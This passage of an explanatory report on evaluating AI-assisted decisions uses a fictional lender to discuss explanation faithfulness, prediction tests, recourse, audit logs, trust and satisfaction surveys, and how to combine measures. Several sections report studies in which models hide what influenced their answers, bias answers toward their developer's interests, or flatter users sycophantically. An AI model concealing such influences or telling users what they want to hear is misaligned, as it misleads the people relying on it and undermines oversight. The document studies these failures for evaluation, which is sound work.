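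$$\frac{30 \times 120 - 10 \times 40}{\sqrt{40 \times 160 \times 70 \times 130}} \approx 0.42$$

where 1 would mean that the explanation mentioned the fact exactly when it mattered.

Many researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the model acknowledges using it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. They acknowledged 79% of hints involving improperly obtained information but only 36% of hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. The overall rate was 69.7% when an AI judge read the reasoning and 82.6% with a method that began by checking for keywords, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

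A reviewer often sees only the final answer, which usually discloses less than the reasoning before it. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found the hint in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, and the reverse in 0.5%. The lender should therefore test the text that its officers read.

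In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), all 15 open-weight models were less likely to state that they were following a user's preference when the preference came from a tool's output instead of the user's message. An AI that reads bank statements through a tool might also be less likely to state how they influenced its answer.

Hint tests are less informative for recent models, which often ignore the hints. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for influences that come from the model's own preferences. When asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability to users considering an investment in Anthropic than to users considering one in OpenAI, and it mostly didn't disclose the influence. OpenAI's models didn't show this bias on the same question. But coding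 agents from both companies gave higher marks to answers labelled as the work of more capable models, and they mostly gave no sign of using the labels. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tasks on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair comparison of the companies.

Another method infers the main reason for a model's decisions from its past choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had small language models choose between pairs of options that differed on four attributes. A simple statistical model fitted to those choices predicted 80% of new ones, but the attribute it identified as decisive matched the one the language model named only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the statistical model.

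Researchers also disagree about whether these tests measure faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that small changes to a prompt, including a request for an explanation, can alter how the model decides. These objections are good reasons not to treat one omission as proof of a false explanation. They matter less for the loan applications, where a sentence about religion changed approvals in a consistent direction and the applicant would want to know that it did.

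### Predicting the AI, and feeling that one understands it

A prediction test measures whether a reviewer can predict the AI's output on new cases. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward prediction, the reviewer sees a case and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual prediction, the reviewer also sees the output, then predicts what the AI would do if a detail of the case changed. The counterfactual version is often better, because in forward prediction an explanation such as "the debt is too high" gives away the output.

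*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests people before and after they see explanations. The lender could test its officers the same way and have a second group repeat the test without explanations, to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice.

A reviewer can score high without understanding the AI. The fictional reviewer's unaided answers match the AI's on 770 of 1,000 applications, so they could predict 77% of its outputs just by giving their own opinion. The evaluator should ask for both the reviewer's own answer and their prediction, and report results separately for the 230 applications where the reviewer and the AI disagree. A reviewer who always predicts their own answer would get all 230 wrong.

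For oversight, knowing whether reviewers can predict the AI's errors is more useful than knowing whether they can predict its outputs. The lender could show loan officers 50 old applications that the AI got wrong and 50 that it got right, and ask which ones it would get wrong. An officer who flags 30 of the errors and 15 of the right decisions has a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8. An officer might predict outputs well but errors badly. For example, they may know that the AI favours long job histories but not that this leads it to underrate people who have just finished training.

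A good score doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) measured how many of 20 outputs people could predict, and warns that such results don't necessarily carry over to how well people perform when working with an AI.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies counterfactual prediction to explanations of language models. In one case, Google's Gemma misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. An explanation that attributes the errors to the original parameter names passes the test because it predicts this change. The researchers then gave AI agents three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped the agents predict the effects of such edits.

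AI predictors are much cheaper than people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can predict the output without using the explanation. If an AI predicts correctly from the case alone, its success doesn't show whether the explanation would help a loan officer.

The explanation satisfaction scale is a questionnaire on which people rate an explanation, including whether they understood it and whether it had enough detail. It measures how clear the explanation felt, so someone could give the highest ratings to a fluent explanation that is false. In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-Centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies and found that their measures often lacked validation. In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) points out that over-reliance can go unnoticed when an evaluation reports only accuracy, trust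 or satisfaction with explanations.

Ratings are still useful for finding explanations that people can't follow. An officer who finds an explanation confusing probably won't use it, however faithful it is.

### Reasons that a decision subject can use

An AI can give a true reason for a decision that is still useless to the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family whose application for US public housing is rejected. Their assets are over the limit and they own a suitable home, either of which is enough to disqualify them, but the AI's explanation mentions only the assets. If the family reduces their assets and reapplies, they will be rejected again.

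Arunkumar measures this with "recourse validity". An explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites could reverse the decision while the request stays the same. When several rules each justify a rejection, the explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from each rule. If the lender rejects anyone with too much debt and anyone with less than a year in their job, an applicant who fails both rules must be told about both. If one rule compares debt with income and the other compares rent with income, citing income alone may be enough.

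In six of the seven rule systems Arunkumar examined, at least 95% of rejections with several reasons had no single reason that would help on its own. The five strongest of 20 language models gave passing explanations in 92% to 99% of such cases, while models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so in 23% to 70%. Even the strongest averaged only 84% when there were four or more reasons. Adding one sentence that asked for every rule raised the pass rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that started below 90%.

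Asking whether an explanation's reasons are correct distinguishes passing from failing explanations less reliably than asking whether acting on the explanation would work. Given one of each, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rated the passing explanation higher 62% of the time when asked about correctness, counting ties as half, and 97% of the time when asked whether acting on it would work.

Passing is a low bar because the explanation doesn't have to include which change to make. When three small models generated advice on what to change, following it exactly worked only 17% to 21% of the time. Some people can't change the relevant facts at all, which an honest explanation would make clear.

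The test is harder to run when a person makes the final decision, because nobody can recompute an officer's judgement. The lender could revise the application as its letter suggests and give the new version to officers who haven't seen the original. The lender also has to explain the final decision. The fictional reviewer rejected 28 applicants whom the AI had recommended approving, so the AI's report contains no reason for those rejections. The reviewer has to supply the reasons, whatever the law requires the lender to tell the applicants.

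### Reconstructing a decision from its records

An auditor who wants to know how the lender reached a decision needs a log with at least these fields:

- the case number, and the times when the AI produced its output, the reviewer opened the file and the decision took effect
- the input data exactly as the AI received it
- the model's version and settings and, for a language model, the full prompt and any documents it retrieved
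- the AI's output, confidence and explanation as they appeared on the reviewer's screen
- the reviewer's identity and the documents they opened
- the reviewer's first answer, if the system asks for one
- the final decision, the reviewer's reasons and any new information behind them
- later events, such as an escalation, an appeal, a reversal or a default

With these fields, an evaluator can also calculate many of the measures in earlier sections, as Lee recommends.

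To score completeness, the auditor draws a random sample of decisions and counts the records in which every required field is filled in or marked as not applicable. The share of fields filled in is less useful because it overstates how complete the records are. If each of the eight fields is present 98% of the time and the gaps are unrelated, about 15% of records will lack at least one. The auditor should also sample overrides separately, since 100 random decisions from the lender would include only about six.

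A complete record can still be wrong, so the auditor should run the stored model version on the stored inputs and check whether the outputs match those recorded. If 70 of 100 outputs match, the 95% confidence interval for the match rate across all records is about 60% to 78%. Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so one mismatch doesn't prove that a record is wrong, and the auditor may need to run each case several times.

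The auditor cannot rerun the reviewer's part of the decision, but can give the record to a second officer and ask who made the decision, what that person knew and why they accepted or changed the AI's output. An entry containing only "approved after review" would fail this test even if every box were filled in.

### Explanations and the acceptance of wrong advice

Designers often add explanations to help reviewers catch errors, but explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* summarises earlier evidence for this, including an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrated on the model's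 reasoning instead of the case.

A common view is that explanations help if they make checking an answer easier than redoing the task. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* credits a version of this argument to Fok and Weld, who hold that an explanation is most useful when a person can use it to confirm or reject the answer. If a lender's AI reports an undeclared debt and links to the line of the bank statement that shows it, an officer can check the claim in a minute. A chart showing that debt had a weight of 0.4 would not let the officer check whether the debt exists.

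Two experiments from 2026 provide some evidence for each side. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw a written explanation, and others saw the AI's separate assessments of the photos and the specifications. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Everyone could click to open the AI's source documents.

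| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Car prices, no explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| Car prices, explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |
| Car prices, combined assessment only | 69.8% | 58.1% |
| Car prices, separate assessments too | 74.7% | 64.2% |
| Fact-checking, no explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Fact-checking, reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Fact-checking, reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

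In the car experiment, explanations significantly increased acceptance of correct advice but not of incorrect advice. When the separate photo and specification assessments agreed, they increased acceptance of both, which cut the share of errors that people caught from 37.5% to 25.0%. People seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, although both assessments came from the same model and the AI was no more accurate when they agreed.

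Showing the separate assessments still raised overall accuracy by about two points, because the AI was usually right. If the effects on acceptance stayed the same, the display would make decisions worse once the AI's accuracy fell below about 55%.

In the fact-checking experiment, explanations didn't significantly change how often participants accepted right or wrong advice. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence helped people examine the AI's claims, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. This fits the argument about easy checking, but every participant had the documents, so the experiment can't show that they prevented over-reliance. Participants could also reject wrong advice by asking for more research, without finding the right answer. Only 55% to 57% of people who saw written explanations opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those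 who didn't, so explanations may have replaced some of the checking.

In the same experiment, people rated the verdict explanations as more useful than a bare restatement of the verdict (5.1 against 4.7 out of 7), although their decisions were no better. Ratings alone would therefore have given a different impression of the explanations.

The argument about checking is plausible, but these experiments differ in too many ways to settle it. Researchers could test it directly by randomising both the explanation and access to the evidence, then measuring how often participants catch errors and how long they spend on each case.

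### Choosing a test

A developer comparing explanation methods should use deletion tests for importance scores and paired inputs for written reasons. A manager deciding how to train reviewers needs a prediction test that includes the AI's errors. A satisfaction scale is enough to find confusing wording. The best test of a letter to a rejected applicant is whether acting on its reasons would get the applicant accepted. For audits and disputes, the best test is whether someone can reconstruct the decision from the log.

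The lender can't use any of these tests to decide whether to show explanations to its officers. To decide that, it should randomly show or hide the explanations and compare the catch rate and the false override rate with and without them.

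## Measuring satisfaction, trust and workload

Evaluators usually measure satisfaction, trust and workload with questionnaires, which give results much sooner than outcome measures such as loan defaults. But people can like a system that makes their decisions worse, so favorable scores are weak evidence of good decisions.

### Whose satisfaction counts

A loan officer wants a screen that is quick to read and advice that doesn't create extra work. An applicant wants the loan, a prompt answer and a fair hearing. A customer of a chat service wants help with a problem and often some reassurance. Usually nobody else checks the advice before the customer acts on it.

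A change can please one group and annoy another. If the fictional lender dropped its interviews, officers with long queues might be relieved, but applicants with unusual incomes would lose the chance to explain them. The lender should therefore report officers' and applicants' scores separately.

### Adjusting for the decision

Suppose a lender asks all 1,000 loan applicants to rate its process from 1 to 5, and everyone answers. Their ratings would depend heavily on whether they got the loan.

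| | Approved | Their average rating | Rejected | Their average rating | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 434 | 4.4 | 166 | 2.4 | 3.85 |
| Group B | 178 | 4.4 | 222 | 2.0 | 3.07 |

Group B seems much less satisfied, but the lender also approved far fewer of its members. To adjust for this, an evaluator can calculate what each group's average would be if both had the same approval rate $p$:

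$$\text{adjusted rating} = p \times \text{rating by approved} + (1-p) \times \text{rating by rejected}$$

Adjusted to the overall approval rate of 61.2%, the ratings are 3.62 for group A and 3.47 for group B. About four-fifths of the original gap came from the decisions. The rest came from rejected applicants in group B, who rated the process 0.4 points lower than those in group A. The lender could look for a cause, such as less helpful letters.

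The adjustment also removes legitimate complaints. The team wrongly rejects 26% of good applicants in group B and only 6% in group A, and those people have good reason to be dissatisfied. The lender should publish both the raw and the adjusted ratings, next to the true positive gap.

Comparing two processes this way is riskier, because they may reject different people. If a new process rejected only applicants who expected to fail, ratings among the rejected could rise even though nobody got better treatment. The lender can avoid this by asking about the interview before applicants learn the decision. It can also randomise something that happens after the decision, such as which of two rejection letters an applicant receives. Ratings from approved applicants also need adjusting if their loan terms differ, because someone who asked for $50,000 and got $20,000 may not feel successful.

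### Three standard questionnaires

The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke developed in the 1980s, has ten statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as one about wanting to use the system frequently, and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable. Each odd item scores the answer minus 1, and each even item scores 5 minus the answer. The total is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score from 0 to 100:

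$$\text{score} = 2.5\left[\sum_{\text{odd}}(x_i - 1) + \sum_{\text{even}}(5 - x_i)\right]$$

An officer who answers 4 to every odd item and 2 to every even one gets 3 points on each of the ten items, and a score of 75. One who answers 4 throughout gets only 50, because agreeing with the negative statements offsets agreeing with the positive ones. Averages across many products are around 68, so 75 is somewhat above average, but it doesn't mean that 75% of users are satisfied.

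NASA's Task Load Index measures workload on six scales from 0 to 100. They cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own view of their performance, where 0 means perfect and 100 means failure. In the original version, the person also goes through all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight $w_i$ is the number of times the person picks it, and the score is

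$$\text{workload} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the rating.

| | Mental | Physical | Time | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 70 | 10 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Weight | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

This officer's workload is 980/15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average, which here is 50. The two scores can differ a lot, so evaluators need to report which one they used.

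A common measure of trust is the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate each statement from 1 to 7. Seven statements express trust, for example that the system is reliable, and five express distrust, for example that it is deceptive. To get a single score, evaluators subtract each distrust answer from 8 and average all 12 items. Someone who answers 5 to every trust item and 2 to every distrust item scores 5.4. Later analyses have tended to find that trust and distrust are partly separate, so reporting two averages is safer. In this example, they are 5.0 for trust and 2.0 for distrust.

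### How well the questionnaires fit AI systems

None of the usability statements is about the accuracy of the system's output. If the lender switched to a much less accurate AI but kept the same interface, officers who rarely learn how loans turn out might give the system the same score.

A low score on the workload index can be misleading. A reviewer who misses errors without knowing it will rate their own performance as good, which lowers the score. A low rating for mental demand may also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking.

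The lender wants trust to be high for an accurate AI and low for a poor one, so it can't interpret an average trust score of 5.4 without knowing how good the AI is. The lender could test the scale by having officers review old applications with a deliberately degraded AI and checking whether the score falls. The score may fall too slowly to be a useful warning, since physicians working with a failing AI in the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI.

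Trust ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who reported more trust followed the AI's recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.43. But trust explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so, and following the AI is good only when it is right. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected ratings, most often of confidence and trust, alongside behavioural measures. They conclude that neither confidence nor trust ratings necessarily show whether people rely on the AI appropriately.

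People may also have no basis for an accurate rating. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the AI's record made no significant difference.

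The researchers chose questions that people did badly on, so professionals might notice more in their own field. But loan officers get this kind of feedback late or not at all, so their trust in an AI probably depends on things other than its accuracy.

### Experiments in which ratings did not match performance

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the fat content of a meal was above a given level. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, explained its answer with either examples of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. When the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with the examples and 48% with the ingredient list. Yet 65% of the people who saw both said they trusted the AI more with the ingredient list, and 63% preferred it.

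A different group, who had to predict the AI's answer instead of judging the meal themselves, had the opposite preference, with 62% preferring the examples. So people's ratings after a demonstration, where they study the AI closely, may not match their ratings after a day of ordinary work.

A follow-up, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested cognitive forcing with 199 people who had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click to see the suggestion. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately, compared with 48% with forcing. But even with forcing, people did worse on these questions than they did without any AI. They found the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 27% with forcing and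 8% with immediate advice.

| Average rating out of 5 | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it frequently | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| System was complex | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The designs that reduced over-reliance got slightly worse ratings on all three questions, but only the difference in complexity was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people dislike designs that make them think.

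People who trusted the AI more, or wanted to use it more often, did significantly worse when it was wrong. The question about frequent use is almost identical to the first item of the System Usability Scale, so a good usability score can come partly from the people who miss the most errors. People who found the task difficult were better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, which supports the worry about low workload scores. These are correlations between people doing a 15-minute online task, so they don't show that making a loan officer's job harder would help.

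### Feeling faster

Reviewers can believe that AI sped up their work when it slowed them down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random half. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

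The size of the slowdown is less certain than the gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-analysed the data and found that tasks took 19% longer by one kind of average and 24% longer by another. With a more cautious method for small samples, the 95% interval for the 19% figure runs from −0.2% to 41.6%. This just includes zero but is far from the 20% saving that the developers reported.

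The trial doesn't show that AI slows developers down now. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025 with 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new ones (15% less to 9% more). The researchers consider this very weak evidence because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The missing developers and tasks were probably the ones AI helped most, so the researchers think a real speed-up is likely.

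In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found a median self-reported gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not be worth doing, such as making a polished dashboard for unimportant data. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

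### Preferring an AI that agrees

People tend to rate an AI more highly when it agrees with them, and researchers call an AI that agrees too readily "sycophantic". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments, 1,604 participants either read an AI's response to a personal conflict or discussed one of their own with an AI. Those given sycophantic responses rated them about 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the first experiment, other people had already judged the user to be in the wrong, so by that standard participants preferred the worse advice.

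*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one to be more sycophantic, and one to be less sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version as significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

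However, neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary model already agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. Each study also had only about 50 people per version, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. Most participants never saw the accuracy they were said to undervalue, because they discussed open questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard. The quality of their finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions either.

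Professional reviewers seem to have the same tendency. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis, saw an AI's recommendation, and rated it as more trustworthy when it matched their diagnosis. At the fictional lender, an AI that predicted each officer's answer and repeated it would probably get high trust scores. But it would correct none of the 220 mistakes that the reviewer makes alone, and the team's accuracy would fall from 85.2% to 78%.

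Training an AI on users' ratings can make it more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues warn that positive feedback directly rewards sycophancy, and that developers have little incentive to reduce it because it keeps people coming back.

### The case for taking satisfaction seriously

A design that catches many errors in a trial will catch fewer in practice if reviewers avoid using it. Suppose a demanding new screen would raise the catch rate from 21% to 40%, but officers bypass it on half of their files. They would catch about 46 of the AI's 150 errors. A less demanding design that raised the catch rate to only 33% would catch about 50 if officers used it on every file. Officers who dislike a tool may also rush through its steps or look for another job, and their replacements will take time to learn the work.

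The second METR trial shows how strongly preferences can affect behavior. Some developers stayed out of the trial, and one who took part completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Reviewers who dislike a checking procedure could avoid it just as readily.

Workload can also rise in places managers don't measure. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. The tools made programmers more productive, but after firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A survey of the people writing the code could show satisfaction rising while the reviewers' queue grew. The study didn't measure how reviewers felt about the work or whether they quit, so it doesn't show that overload leads to abandonment, though that is plausible.

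These are good reasons to measure satisfaction, but not to choose the system with the highest score. The ratings in *To Trust or to Think* suggest that the conflict may be small in practice. Forcing lowered ratings of trust and willingness to use the system by less than 0.2 points out of 5 each, and people still preferred AI with forcing to no AI. The lender could set a minimum satisfaction score, then choose the design with the best catch rate and false override rate among those that meet it.

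### What to report beside a satisfaction score

To measure behaviour, evaluators should report the catch rate and the false override rate for the same reviewers over the same period, along with how often reviewers skip a step or use another tool. Logs can supply some of this with little effort, but Kulveit and colleagues caution that developers need to know what a log signal measures before they optimise for it. For example, reviewers could click less per file because the screen is better or because they are checking less.

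The lender should measure review time with and without the AI, rather than asking officers to estimate it, and report it alongside the errors that remain after review. Lijo gives an example from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants who had the model and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but only 60.0% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. The model saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 0.245 errors, so it was worth using on that task only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes (11.5 ÷ 0.245) to correct.

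**Response rate.** Only about 2% of the people whom METR emailed completed its survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. If 40% of the lender's approved applicants and 15% of its rejected ones returned the questionnaire, the average rating would be 4.0, although the average for all applicants is 3.5. Weighting the answers by the true numbers of approvals and rejections would correct this, as long as the people who reply are typical of others with the same outcome. When the lender surveys reviewers, it should include those who have left or stopped using the tool, because a survey of the remaining users will miss the most dissatisfied.

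A report of satisfaction ratings should also include outcomes. For decision subjects, it should give the approval rate and separate ratings from approved and rejected people. For reviewers, it should give the accuracy of their final decisions. Suppose 41 of a lender's 50 loan officers rate a new review screen and its usability score is 78, up from 66 for the old one, while the median review time falls from 22 minutes to 14. If officers caught 60 of 200 seeded errors with the old screen but only 36 of 200 with the new one, the higher score and shorter reviews may both come from less checking.

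## Combining the measures into one judgement

An evaluator who has measured accuracy, fairness, transparency, satisfaction and error-catching may still not know which system to choose, because the measures often rank systems differently. Suppose the fictional lender tests three review screens with the same AI, including its current screen, Design P.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.2% | 84.0% | 86.4% |
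| True positive gap | 19.8 points | 12.0 points | 16.0 points |
| Prediction test | 60% | 72% | 50% |
| Usability score | 82 | 64 | 74 |
| Catch rate | 21% | 45% | 27% |

The prediction test score is the share of the AI's past decisions that officers correctly judge to be right or wrong. By this measure, R's officers do no better than guessing.

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. None of these three options dominates another, so the lender can't choose without deciding how much of one measure to give up for another.

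### What published frameworks say about weighing results

Lee sorts measures by four questions: what happened, how people used the AI, what went wrong, and what changed over time. One measure is the "reliance slope", the share of correct advice people accept minus the share of wrong advice they accept. For the lender's current screen, it is 96.5% minus 78.7%, or about 18 points. Lee calls the framework a starting point and gives no weights and no rule for choosing between systems that do well on different measures.

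*Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) offers a decision tree for choosing measures according to who leads the work. If the AI leads, the tree emphasises efficiency and how the AI handles uncertainty. If a person leads, it emphasises communication, usability and satisfaction, and if they share the lead, adaptability and the division of tasks. The framework recommends a weighted average for the overall score, with weights that depend on who leads, but leaves the weights to future research. Nobody had tried the framework on a real system when the paper appeared, and it leaves out behavioural and ethical questions. At the lender a person makes the decision, so the tree's emphasis on usability would favour P, the design that misses the most AI errors.

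Kulveit and colleagues group measures into team performance, outcomes for the human user (such as learning and mental effort), and how smoothly the person and the AI work together. They say evaluators should weight these differently for different kinds of work. When an AI recommends and a person decides, they would prioritize calibration, the quality of overrides and the person's sense of control. When an AI decides and a person supervises, they would put error detection and sustained attention first. These priorities suit the lender better, but Kulveit and colleagues give no numerical weights, and none of their listed measures covers fairness between groups.

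Only Chatrath and colleagues, whose work on referral to clinicians appeared earlier, give a complete rule. If $R(\pi)$ is the reliability of an arrangement $\pi$, $C(\pi)$ its cost and $Y$ the required reliability, the organisation should

$$\text{minimise } C(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi) \ge Y$$

The organisation can add a limit on rare but severe losses. If no arrangement meets the conditions, it shouldn't deploy any of those it tested. Otherwise, it commits to one arrangement and then checks it on cases that weren't used in the selection.

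Their method also combines measures within each case. An organisation can count a case as successful only if the answer is right and the process met certain requirements, such as citing the right evidence. Suppose 85% of the lender's decisions are right, 90% come with usable reasons and 95% have complete records. The average is 90%, but the share of applications with all three could be anywhere from 70% to 85%, depending on how much the failures overlap. An applicant who got a wrong decision gains little from a complete record, so counting the cases that succeed in every respect is often more informative than averaging the percentages.

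### Adding up the scores

The simplest way to report the results is to publish the table and let the decision-maker study it. This hides nothing, but two managers could read the same table and choose different designs without stating what they disagreed about.

A weighted sum forces them to state it. The fullest guide to building one is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It is about ranking countries, but the arithmetic is the same. Because measures come in different units, evaluators first put them on a common scale. In min-max rescaling, the worst option gets 0, the best gets 1, and an option with value $x$ gets

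$$I = \frac{x - \text{worst}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}}$$

The overall score is then $\sum_i w_i I_i$, where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. For the lender, the first four measures become:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| True positive gap | 0 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Prediction test | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| Usability | 1 | 0 | 0.56 |

The catch rate stays out of the sum for now, because accuracy already includes every error that reviewers catch.

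These are the totals under five ways of adding up the scores. In the fifth, the lender has also tested a design S, which is worse than all the others on all four measures (accuracy 80%, gap 25 points, prediction test 45%, usability 60).

| | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | R |
| Fairness counts double | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.51 | Q |
| Satisfaction counts double | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.52 | P |
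| Raw percentages, with 100 minus the gap | 76.9 | 77.0 | 73.6 | Q |
| Equal weights, with S in the comparison | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.63 | Q |

**Changing the weights.** The three designs score almost the same with equal weights, so the choice of weights decides which one wins. Q has the smallest gap and wins when the gap counts double, while P has the highest usability score and wins when usability counts double.

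The ranking depends on whether the scores are rescaled before they are combined. Rescaling makes the 2.4-point gap between the best and worst accuracy count as much as the 22-point gap between the best and worst prediction scores, so one point of accuracy counts as much as about nine points on the prediction test. With raw percentages, a point counts the same on both measures. R's small lead in accuracy then counts for little against its large deficit on the prediction test, and R falls from first to last. The weights were "equal" both times, but the arithmetic set these ratios and nobody at the lender chose them.

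Adding S, a design nobody would pick, changes the ranking of P, Q and R without changing how they perform. It stretches the accuracy scale from 2.4 points to 6.4, so each point of accuracy loses more than 60% of its value, while a point on the prediction test loses less than 20%. R depended most on accuracy, so it drops to last. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) traces this kind of reversal to Belton and Gear, who demonstrated it in 1983 in a method called the Analytic Hierarchy Process.

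Fixing the ends of each scale in advance is better than removing dominated options before rescaling. Removing them would exclude S, but the result would still depend on which of the remaining designs the lender had happened to test. The lender could set the accuracy scale from 78% (the reviewer alone) to 93% (the oracle ceiling), the gap from 25 points to 0, the prediction test from 50% to 100% and usability from 0 to 100. Q then scores 0.50, P 0.43 and R 0.42, whether or not S is included. The fixed ends still imply exchange rates (a point of accuracy is worth 3.3 points on the prediction test), but the lender can see and debate them.

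### Ranks and votes

Evaluators can avoid rescaling by using only the order of the options on each measure. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) proposes eight such rules for comparing AI systems, arguing that averaging treats all measures as if they were of the same kind. In the lender's case, ranks don't identify a best design. Each design's positions on the four measures add up to 8, and when any two designs are compared, each ranks higher on two measures.

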